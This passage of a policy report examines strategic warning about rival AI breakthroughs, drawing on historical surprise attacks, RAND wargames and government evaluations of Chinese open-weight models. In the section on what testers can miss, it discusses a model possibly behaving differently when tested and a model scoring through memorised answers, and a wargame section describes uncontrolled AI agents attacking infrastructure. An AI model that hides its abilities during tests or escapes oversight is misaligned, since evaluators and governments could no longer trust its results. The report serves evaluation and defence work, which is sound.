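| Better intelligence raises this to 50% | 10% | 30% | 45% |

The extra intelligence adds only four percentage points if leaders ignore or mishandle most warnings, but 18 if they nearly always respond well. Historians and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about which case is closer to the truth.

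### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

In the mid-1950s, RAND researcher Roberta Wohlstetter began studying the 39 volumes of hearings that Congress had published on Japan's attack of 7 December 1941. Her book *Pearl Harbor* (1962) describes a US government that could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. She wrote that the country had never before had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

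The United States also had plenty of specific warnings. An admiral in Hawaii had written a year earlier that Japan's first attack would probably be an air raid on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November the Navy told its Pacific commanders to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days. It also knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, which embassy staff often do when they expect to leave soon. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected the approaching aircraft, but the officer on duty told them to disregard the signal because he was expecting American bombers.

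Wohlstetter called the clues that pointed to the attack on Pearl Harbor "signals" and everything else "noise". Some of the noise was accurate information about other plans. Naval analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack British Malaya, and it did so at almost the same time. General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, responded to the warnings by guarding against sabotage. He parked his aircraft close together so that sentries could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. He acted on the warnings but chose the wrong action, which is a failure at Mahnken's fourth step.

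Poor communication made matters worse. Both services had orders to protect their sources by telling as few people as possible, and the Navy did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii about the code burning. An agency watching a rival's AI project would face the same choice between protecting its source and sharing a warning. If it broke into a Chinese laboratory and learned which flaw the laboratory's model had found, it could warn every power company. But the laboratory might notice the sudden repairs and start looking for the intruder.

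Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage the 9/11 commission later quoted, that a signal becomes clear only after the event. Thomas Schelling called the failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" in his foreword to her book (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). If he was right, replacing a few careless officers would not prevent another such failure.

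She herself concluded that no source would ever provide certainty, and that "our plans must work without it". She argued that defences must be able to function without warning because "we cannot rely on strategic warning". A country should still use any warning it gets. But because the signals will probably be ambiguous, it should plan responses that make sense even if the alarm may be false, and that it can repeat without starting a nuclear war. Her advice implies both standing defences and triggers with a modest first response.

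*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later study, finds more value in ambiguous evidence. It models how an analyst should weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing an attack, and concludes that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was highly informative. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, had assumed that the carriers he could not hear were still in home waters.

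When an AI laboratory stops publishing, the warning is similarly ambiguous. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a laboratory is building a secret military system. It expects 80 percent of laboratories with such a project to stop publishing, and 20 percent of other laboratories to stop for commercial reasons. If the laboratory stops publishing, the chance that it has a secret project rises to about 17 percent. That would not justify confronting Beijing, but it might justify making some repairs sooner.

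### Leaders who have the warning and wait

Most major wars between 1939 and 1980 began with a surprise attack, usually after the victim had received substantial evidence that it was coming. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argues that these attacks succeeded because political leaders disbelieved the warnings their intelligence services gave them. If he is right, gathering more intelligence would have made little difference.

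People often reject a warning because they already have a theory about the enemy. In 1973 Israeli intelligence relied on "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent an Israeli counterattack deep inside Egypt. According to Copple, Egypt had also held an exercise near the Suez Canal every year, so its troop movements looked routine. Two days before the attack, Egypt appeared to be sending reservists home. Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice but began calling up its reserves only on the morning of 6 October, the day the war started.

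This case only partly supports Betts, because one of the main disbelievers was Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence. Better analysis might have helped the ministers he advised. Similarly, American and British intelligence gave three months' warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Germany and France did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. So intelligence services can share their leaders' disbelief, and a government that wants to avoid this needs analysts willing to challenge the prevailing theory.

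Before DeepSeek R1, the prevailing theory was that AI progress required the most advanced chips. A minister who is sure that Chinese laboratories are a year behind may treat a report of a breakthrough as propaganda. A steady flow of ordinary civilian models could also make a laboratory's preparations for a military project look routine, as Egypt's repeated exercises did for its preparations for the 1973 war.

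Leaders may also resist a warning because it conflicts with a policy they are pursuing. Copple cites Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who argue that American agencies gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In their account, presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise those warnings because they were committed to other policies. Langan Riekhof and Lin, however, count Tet as a case that the analysts themselves misjudged. A president who had just announced an AI dialogue with Beijing would have a similar motive to hope that a report of secret Chinese AI work was wrong.

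False alarms weaken later warnings. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised because it feared an Egyptian attack. Zeira had doubted the danger, and when no attack came he gained credibility, months before he wrongly dismissed the signs of the October attack. At Pearl Harbor, a destroyer reported at 6:53 that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. The Navy had received many false reports of submarines, so commanders asked for confirmation, and they were still waiting for it when the bombers arrived. Officials who follow AI hear of supposed breakthroughs every few weeks, most of which require no emergency response, so they can easily become just as sceptical.

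Acting on a warning also costs money, and leaders have to accept that cost immediately, while the attack is still uncertain. After the Russian invasion, President Zelensky said that warning Ukrainians openly would have cost the economy $7 billion a month.

Finally, leaders may fear that preparing for an attack will provoke one. Stalin had many warnings of the German invasion of 1941 but thought he could prevent it by holding back defensive measures that might look provocative. Governments should have less reason to fear this with AI, because repairing a country's own computers threatens nobody. They may still hesitate over more visible measures, such as banning a rival's models from public offices just before a summit.

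### A capability may have no date or place

The historical cases all involve attacks, and a new AI capability is not an attack. An army that plans to invade has to move people and equipment to a particular place by a particular time. In February 2022, field hospitals near the Ukrainian border gave tactical warning days before the first bombardment. A rival that has trained a dangerous model does not need to move anything or choose a target before it acts, so the evidence may get no clearer as the danger approaches.

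False alarms about AI capabilities are harder to recognise than false alarms about invasions. If analysts predict an invasion in May and nothing happens, it is clear by June that they were wrong or that the enemy changed its mind. If they report that China has a model able to shut down power stations, and China never uses it, the report may still have been accurate. But a minister may remember it as another false alarm and pay less attention to the next warning.

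The missing date also makes an alert more expensive, because no one knows how long to maintain it. An army can stay at high readiness for a few weeks when it expects an attack. A power company told only that a rival may have a new capability does not know whether to pay for extra shifts for a few days or for three years. A minister could believe the whole report and still not know what to do, so disbelief may not be the main reason governments fail to act.

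Copple attended a planning session in which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" of an impending war, and disagreed more at the end than at the start. She recommends plans that use ambiguous warning, based on the enemy's posture and readiness to fight. For AI, the equivalent would be to act on what a rival's model can do, without waiting for proof that somebody intends to use it. Officials can sometimes watch an AI capability at work. A minister who has seen a model comparable to the rival's stop the pumps in a replica of a water company's network would find the threat harder to dismiss than one who has read a classified summary.

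### When leaders do act

The American intelligence scholar Erik Dahl is more optimistic. He compares failures such as Pearl Harbor with successes such as the Battle of Midway and argues that leaders act on a warning when it is precise and they are receptive to it. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway Island. Layton, who had misread the fleet's silence in December, told Admiral Nimitz roughly when and where the Japanese aircraft would appear. Nimitz sent his carriers to wait for them, and later told Layton that his prediction had been off by five minutes, five degrees and five miles.

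Dahl's argument supports spending on intelligence, but only on the kind that produces details a leader can use. The statement "China is making rapid progress in hacking" is true but gives a leader nothing specific to act on. A report that a named Chinese unit has begun testing a model against a particular make of pump controller would let water companies disconnect those controllers. But a software-driven jump usually produces the vague kind of warning first, and by the time intelligence identifies a target, the attacker may already be inside the network.

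Scholars may also underestimate how often warnings work. Ikani (2025) observes in *Beyond the Binary* that research on warning focuses on isolated failures, and that the usual labels of success and failure leave out cases where a warning reduced the harm without preventing the crisis. Successes are also harder to see. Booth and Reddie (2026) write in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence.

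An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Enemies plan 100 attacks on a government, which is warned each time and acts on 70 of the warnings. In 50 of those cases, the enemy sees the preparations and gives up. Historians later study the 50 attacks that took place and find that the government ignored the warning in 30 of them, or 60 percent. They might conclude that governments usually ignore warnings, although this one acted on 70 percent. The 50 abandoned attacks may even look like false alarms. The distortion weakens any estimate of a based on famous disasters, though it does not prove that leaders usually respond well.

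Ikani proposes scoring a warning on three scales: how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the warning was communicated within the organisation, and how receptive the decision-makers were. She uses 23 public records to apply them to Britain's warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and European Union warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Performance often differed significantly between the scales. Three cases chosen to illustrate a method can't show how often governments act on warnings, but the scales separate problems that need different remedies. For example, an agency whose analysts are right but whose reports don't reach ministers needs better communication more than it needs to collect more intelligence.

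### What officials did in RAND's exercises

No government has publicly faced a rival's secret AI breakthrough, so the nearest evidence about AI comes from simulated crises. By late 2025, RAND had run its "Day After AGI" exercises 52 times with nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. The exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future and typically take two hours. Between 10 and 16 people play the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and they debate what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they debate again. Note-takers record the questions that divided them and the tools they wished they had.

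*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises in which participants first learned from US intelligence that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently. Precision in Dahl's sense was therefore not enough, because participants who had been given a date still disagreed about what would happen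 when it came.

Cyber Surprise is the closest of these scenarios to a software-driven jump. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account in the newsletter Faster, Please! of RAND's report on six sessions in 2025, describes a fictional Chinese system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone networks, and cripple Taiwan's systems just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive.

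Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit their remaining access before they lost it, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Betts would have predicted disbelief instead. Yet the participants had no reliable information about what the system could do, or about how far comparable American models had progressed. If real leaders behaved this way, a rash response to a poor warning would be a greater danger than disbelief. The scenario also weakens the argument that repairing one's own computers cannot provoke anybody. China's repairs closed the holes that American spies were using, and losing that access was part of what alarmed the participants.

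*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants had no warning before a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. When the exercises began, the attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and tried to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if terrorists were responsible, they would have wanted China in an international coalition. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attack came from AI agents outside anyone's control, which called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Mobilising against China during that week would have made this cooperation much harder. Fear of further attacks nevertheless pushed participants towards more aggressive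 measures.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which players had similar trouble. A Chinese campaign to exploit American anger over AI mixed propaganda, hacking and physical attacks with genuine protest, and players struggled to identify who was behind it in time to respond.

Three European exercises in 2026 showed how a government's own interests can delay action. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues asked 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France to play cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large numbers of cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded company. Ministers who acted against the company would have to admit their own failure and damage a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's account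 of its risks. A competitor then published an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers' influence over the first company no longer solved the problem. Shamir and colleagues found that without clear thresholds, participants spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis instead of responding.

### What participants wanted beforehand

Participants often asked for measures that would help no matter who turned out to be responsible. In Robot Insurgency, they called for "no-regret" measures such as hardening infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A minister can order these without first winning agreement on whether China is responsible. They are similar to the actions that Roberta Wohlstetter wanted governments to arrange in advance for ambiguous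 signals.

They also discovered how little they knew about their own country. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it, so they used the US Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They did not know whether the government could shut down selected machines, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. European officials also had no basic assessment of which systems were most exposed to AI-enabled attacks. A government can fill these gaps without learning anything about a rival. It could then do more with a vague warning, which would raise *a* in the formula.

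Other requests would need help from outside government. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, probably with experts from AI companies. They also wanted an existing private channel to Beijing, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a way to communicate that would survive an attack on telephone networks. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment the country needed. The European officials thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a broad public warning.

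Many of these answers recur across the exercises, including those on biological threats described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). This makes them more credible as a list of gaps, but participants could ask for one tool without giving up another, and people in that position tend to ask for both.

### How much a two-hour exercise can prove

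These exercises are a poor test of whether leaders would believe a warning, because participants agree beforehand to take the scenario seriously. Participants also have not received repeated false alarms and will not lose an election over an unnecessary shutdown. Those are two of the main reasons real leaders hesitate, and their absence may partly explain the aggressive choices in Cyber Surprise.

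The players also differed from the people they portrayed. Of the 50 places across Robot Insurgency's four exercises, current or former US government principals filled seven, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. Smith and colleagues say that they slightly changed the scenario between exercises and that judging which policies work best would need many more runs.

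Even a unanimous result would prove little with so few groups. If 60 percent of all possible groups would choose to escalate, six groups in a row would still do so about one time in 20. RAND has since combined results from more games, 26 in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and 17 in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*. The extra games bring in more opinions, but they cover different crises, so they cannot isolate the effect of a better warning. RAND generally presents the series as preparation for crises rather than prediction. Similarly, RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from Breakwater, a newer game on when states might attack a rival's AI industry.

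Booth and Reddie use war games as experiments, with enough players to produce large data sets. Researchers could test Dahl's argument the same way, by recruiting 60 groups and giving half of them, chosen at random, a vague report about a rival's new model. The other half would get a report with the model's name, its likely target and the week of the attack. If the groups with the precise report acted much more often, precision would probably be the reason. To restore some of the disbelief that is missing in a game, the researchers could first put each group through several false alarms and make every alert use up part of a fixed budget.

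Governments could also collect their own evidence. An agency could record every warning it issues about foreign AI, when each minister read it, what the minister did and whether the warning proved accurate. After a few years, it would have a rough estimate of a that counts the ordinary successes historians never hear about.

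## How fast and how well a new foreign model can be tested

A minister who doubts an intelligence report about a foreign AI model can ask for a demonstration if the rival has released the model. Testers can find out what it can do within days or weeks, even if no spy predicted it. Testing can lengthen warning time (W) by convincing officials sooner, but it cannot restore warning that a government has already missed.

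In the United States this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration directed it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and by mid-August 2026 it had published five reports on them, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

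### From release to report

| Model and developer | Release | Official report | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | At most 30 days |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
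| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Announced 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

The figure for R1 makes CAISI look slightly slower than it was, because the plan that ordered the work dates only from July 2025. CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking is a better guide to its early pace. The quickest result came from UK AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), partly because the two institutes tested less. They tested only hacking ability, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score depends on a single set of 41 tasks, so the score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

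*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls for a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. No published official test has been that fast. In three days, a government could probably answer one narrow question, such as whether the model can break into a small company's network, and then take another three weeks to finish the rest of the assessment.

Developers sometimes allow extra time before releasing a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. CAISI's assessment appeared about three weeks after that pause was due to end.

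### Running DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in cloud servers it controlled, instead of sending questions to DeepSeek. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and let the model reason for as long as those settings allowed. To check that it had installed the model correctly, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without this check, a low score might have reflected a mistake by the testers.

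It then used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in five domains. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two OpenAI models solved. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini is a cheaper one.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real programs) | 81 | 73 | 74 |
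| Software | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 79 | No result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported results level with those of GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. Both sets of results could be accurate, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results.

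### What a gap of 460 points means

To combine the nine results, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school exams called item response theory. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, so it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. The chance that a model solves a task is

**P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The chance rises towards 100 percent as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as difficulty exceeds ability.

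CAISI converts ability into points, and every extra 200 points triple the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 75 percent of the time has odds of three to one. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points:

**3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5**

On any given task, GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. The tripling is rounded. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which would put the ratio at about 14.

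The practical difference between the two models depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves it once in ten attempts, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58 percent of the time. But on an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than five percentage points. Both models solve nearly everything in mathematics, so they look almost equal there.

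Converting points into months depends on how fast American models improve. They had gained roughly 460 points in the eight months since GPT-5, so a gap of 460 points counts as eight months. If they had improved twice as fast, the same gap would have counted as four months, though V4 Pro would have been no better at hacking. A government that wants to know how dangerous a model is should therefore look at the tasks it can complete before the lag.

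### Is eight months right?

Critics can fairly object that outsiders cannot inspect a private test. DeepSeek cannot check PortBench for badly written tasks, and CAISI reports to politicians who have a preferred answer. When CAISI published its September 2025 report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI's report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

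The objection matters because the gap comes mostly from three of the nine tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by no more than seven points on the other six. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain, so those three tests make up about half of V4 Pro's score. CAISI also estimated the hacking result from only some of the puzzles. Anyone who distrusted the three tests could reasonably place V4 Pro much closer to the leading American models.

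Public tests have a worse problem, because their answers may end up in a model's training data. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found evidence of this in GLM-5.3, where memorised code had contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined. A tester who counted only correct answers would have credited the model with skill it may not have.

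In software tests, V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the public SWE-Bench tasks but scored only 44 percent on the private PortBench, while GPT-5.5's score barely changed. This drop does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public answers, because GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell just as steeply. PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models.

Results from other testers are a better check. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's February model on 70 short tasks. In longer simulated attacks it got only as far as a model from November 2025, though UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with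 the February model in hacking. The agreement is reassuring, even though the two institutes work closely together.

CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall lag at about six months, two months shorter than V4 Pro's. Some of that difference may come from the choice of tests, because the GLM-5.2 results don't cover abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly.

GLM-5.3 seemed to narrow the gap in hacking further. In September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They also tested it themselves at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and found it close to Mythos Preview, a model from April. On one benchmark GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back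 in focus* by Kumari (2026). These results would put GLM-5.3 about four months behind Mythos Preview.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China cited Anthropic's comparison when they warned that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI still puts the lag at six to seven months on its combined cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap between models can be smaller on one hacking skill than on the average of several.

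The gap has sometimes looked much smaller on public leaderboards. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That month, British and American testers found it significantly worse at hacking than the best American models. By September it had fallen to ninth. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the top American model scored 65 on the index and the top Chinese one 47, and suggested that the lag might have grown to nine months.

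These swings show how little one can learn from a rank, since third place could be one point behind the leader or twenty. They do not show that CAISI was right in May, because newer models had come out and Artificial Analysis had changed its method. Leaderboards are still useful because they appear quickly and are free for governments, so testers can use them to decide which models to examine first.

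Defenders can also use the measured lag as a rough forecast. If open-weight models follow the best closed ones by four to eight months, the hacking skills of today's best American model indicate what anyone may be able to download next spring. UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump. GLM-5.3 appeared the following month. The forecast would be useless if a rival made a software-driven jump, because the rival's model could then do things that no American model had done first.

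### What testers can miss

A test shows what one team got a model to do, which may be less than the model can do. Drawing out a model's best performance, called elicitation, takes time that a fast evaluation does not allow. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out a short instruction that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI also did not test versions with their refusals removed. That omission probably made little difference in hacking, because GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks, but it could matter more in biology.

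A model with a low average score can still sometimes complete a full attack. The British and American testers put Kimi K3 inside a simulated company network, where a full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once somebody gave it access to the network, although the simulation had no defenders trying to stop it.

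Price also matters, because an attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with the American models it used for comparison, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with an American model. If each attempt independently had a 3 percent chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 88 percent of the time. However, V4 Pro may be unable to complete some steps at all, and repeated attempts would not help with those.

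A result can also go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, says that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. It also says that cyber skills developed faster than Z.ai expected and that scores for exploiting flaws more than doubled. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 37 days after CAISI had finished assessing GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and also found that the ability to build attacks had more than doubled, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). This was a modest software-driven jump, and Z.ai made it public. A government still relying on the July report in mid-August would have been badly wrong about Z.ai's capabilities.

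Other people can improve a published model by giving it tools. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese program for finding security holes, run by a DeepSeek model. Testers who examined only the model, with basic tools, might not have expected such an attack. A short test also cannot cover every way an expert could work with a model. Kumari describes how Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention.

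A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers discovered the problem in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads, where one produced up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI testers can similarly try disguising their tasks as everyday work. If they have the weights, they can also train the model briefly on a few examples of the skill they are testing. If its score then jumps, this suggests that the model already had the skill and was not showing it. A score that stays low is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

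### Access through the rival's own service

Many of these checks are impossible if the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own service. The developer can then see every question, so a private test may not stay private. It could also recognise the testers and give them a weaker version, or close their accounts halfway through. The testers cannot retrain the model or remove its refusals, and they cannot be sure that the model stays the same from day to day.

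CAISI avoids these problems where it can by downloading the weights of Chinese models. It notes that the developers' own services might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. When it tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI, the weights were not yet public, and the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests they could run. A government without the weights could spread its questions across ordinary-looking accounts and use tasks it is willing to discard afterwards. This would give it a rough answer as long as foreigners can still use the service. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and testers cannot examine a model that is never released.

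Nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released. If a company finds that customers are misusing a closed model, it can add safeguards, ban users or shut the model down. UK AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model loses those options permanently, because people can copy the weights to private computers and remove the safeguards. The House committees put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, even without altering the weights.

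A test after publication can therefore only help defenders prepare. It is most useful to them if the results show how the model attacked, such as which kinds of flaw it exploited and which barriers stopped it. A power company can act on those details within the week but can do very little with a score of 800.

### What a standing team needs

A government that assembles a testing team only after an alarming release will lose most of the time that testing is meant to save. Computing power is the easiest part to arrange beforehand. At one byte per weight, a copy of a trillion-weight model needs at least eight H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Suppose a simulated attack runs for 20 hours and the team wants ten attempts. One copy of the model would need more than eight days, but ten copies running at once could finish in 20 hours. With spare memory for the model's working data,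 ten copies might take 160 chips. That is few compared with the hundreds of thousands that large AI companies own, but the team needs a contract that guarantees access to them in the week when many others also want to try the new model.

Good private tests take much longer to prepare. The team needs tasks it has never published or sent to a foreign company, and it has to replace them as they leak or become too easy. The mathematics tests in CAISI's report, for example, could no longer separate the leading models. A country also needs tests that reflect its own weak points, such as the replica water networks described earlier.

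Some of the testing staff need security clearances because they compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons or unpatched flaws in government networks. Clearances can take months, so the team has to recruit these people before a model is unexpectedly released. It also needs hackers and biologists who can read the record of a test and judge whether the model solved the problem or remembered the answer. Without them, a fast result may overstate or understate the model's abilities.

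Finally, the team needs somebody with authority who is waiting for its answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, published in ChinaTalk, the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian observes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still fear a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. Another estimate of the lag is unlikely to settle that argument. Officials and testers could instead agree beforehand on the few questions whose answers would set off a trigger. The testers could then send the responsible official a first answer by the third day and correct it as longer tests finish. They should also be free to publish their methods and main results without a minister's approval, because findings that always suit the government will not persuade anyone in an emergency.

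## Models that are never released

A team that tests foreign models cannot test one until its developer publishes it or sells access to it. An internal model, which its developer uses or tests but has not released, can therefore be dangerous for months without activating any policy triggered by release. The developer may be a company that has not launched the model yet or a government ministry that never intends to release it.

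*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that released models are much easier to notice because a release brings user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, whatever the company chooses to say. Internal use produces none of these, so outsiders depend mostly on what the company tells them.

Official comparisons have the same gap. When CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on 1 May 2026, it compared only publicly released American and Chinese models. That excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 24 days earlier. The real gap also depends on how long each side keeps its models before releasing them:

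**real gap = measured gap + a − b**

If American developers hold a model back for two months before release and Chinese developers hold one back for six, an eight-month gap between their releases means a real gap of four months. If the Chinese developers hold theirs back for ten months, there is no real gap. This calculation leaves out models that are never released.

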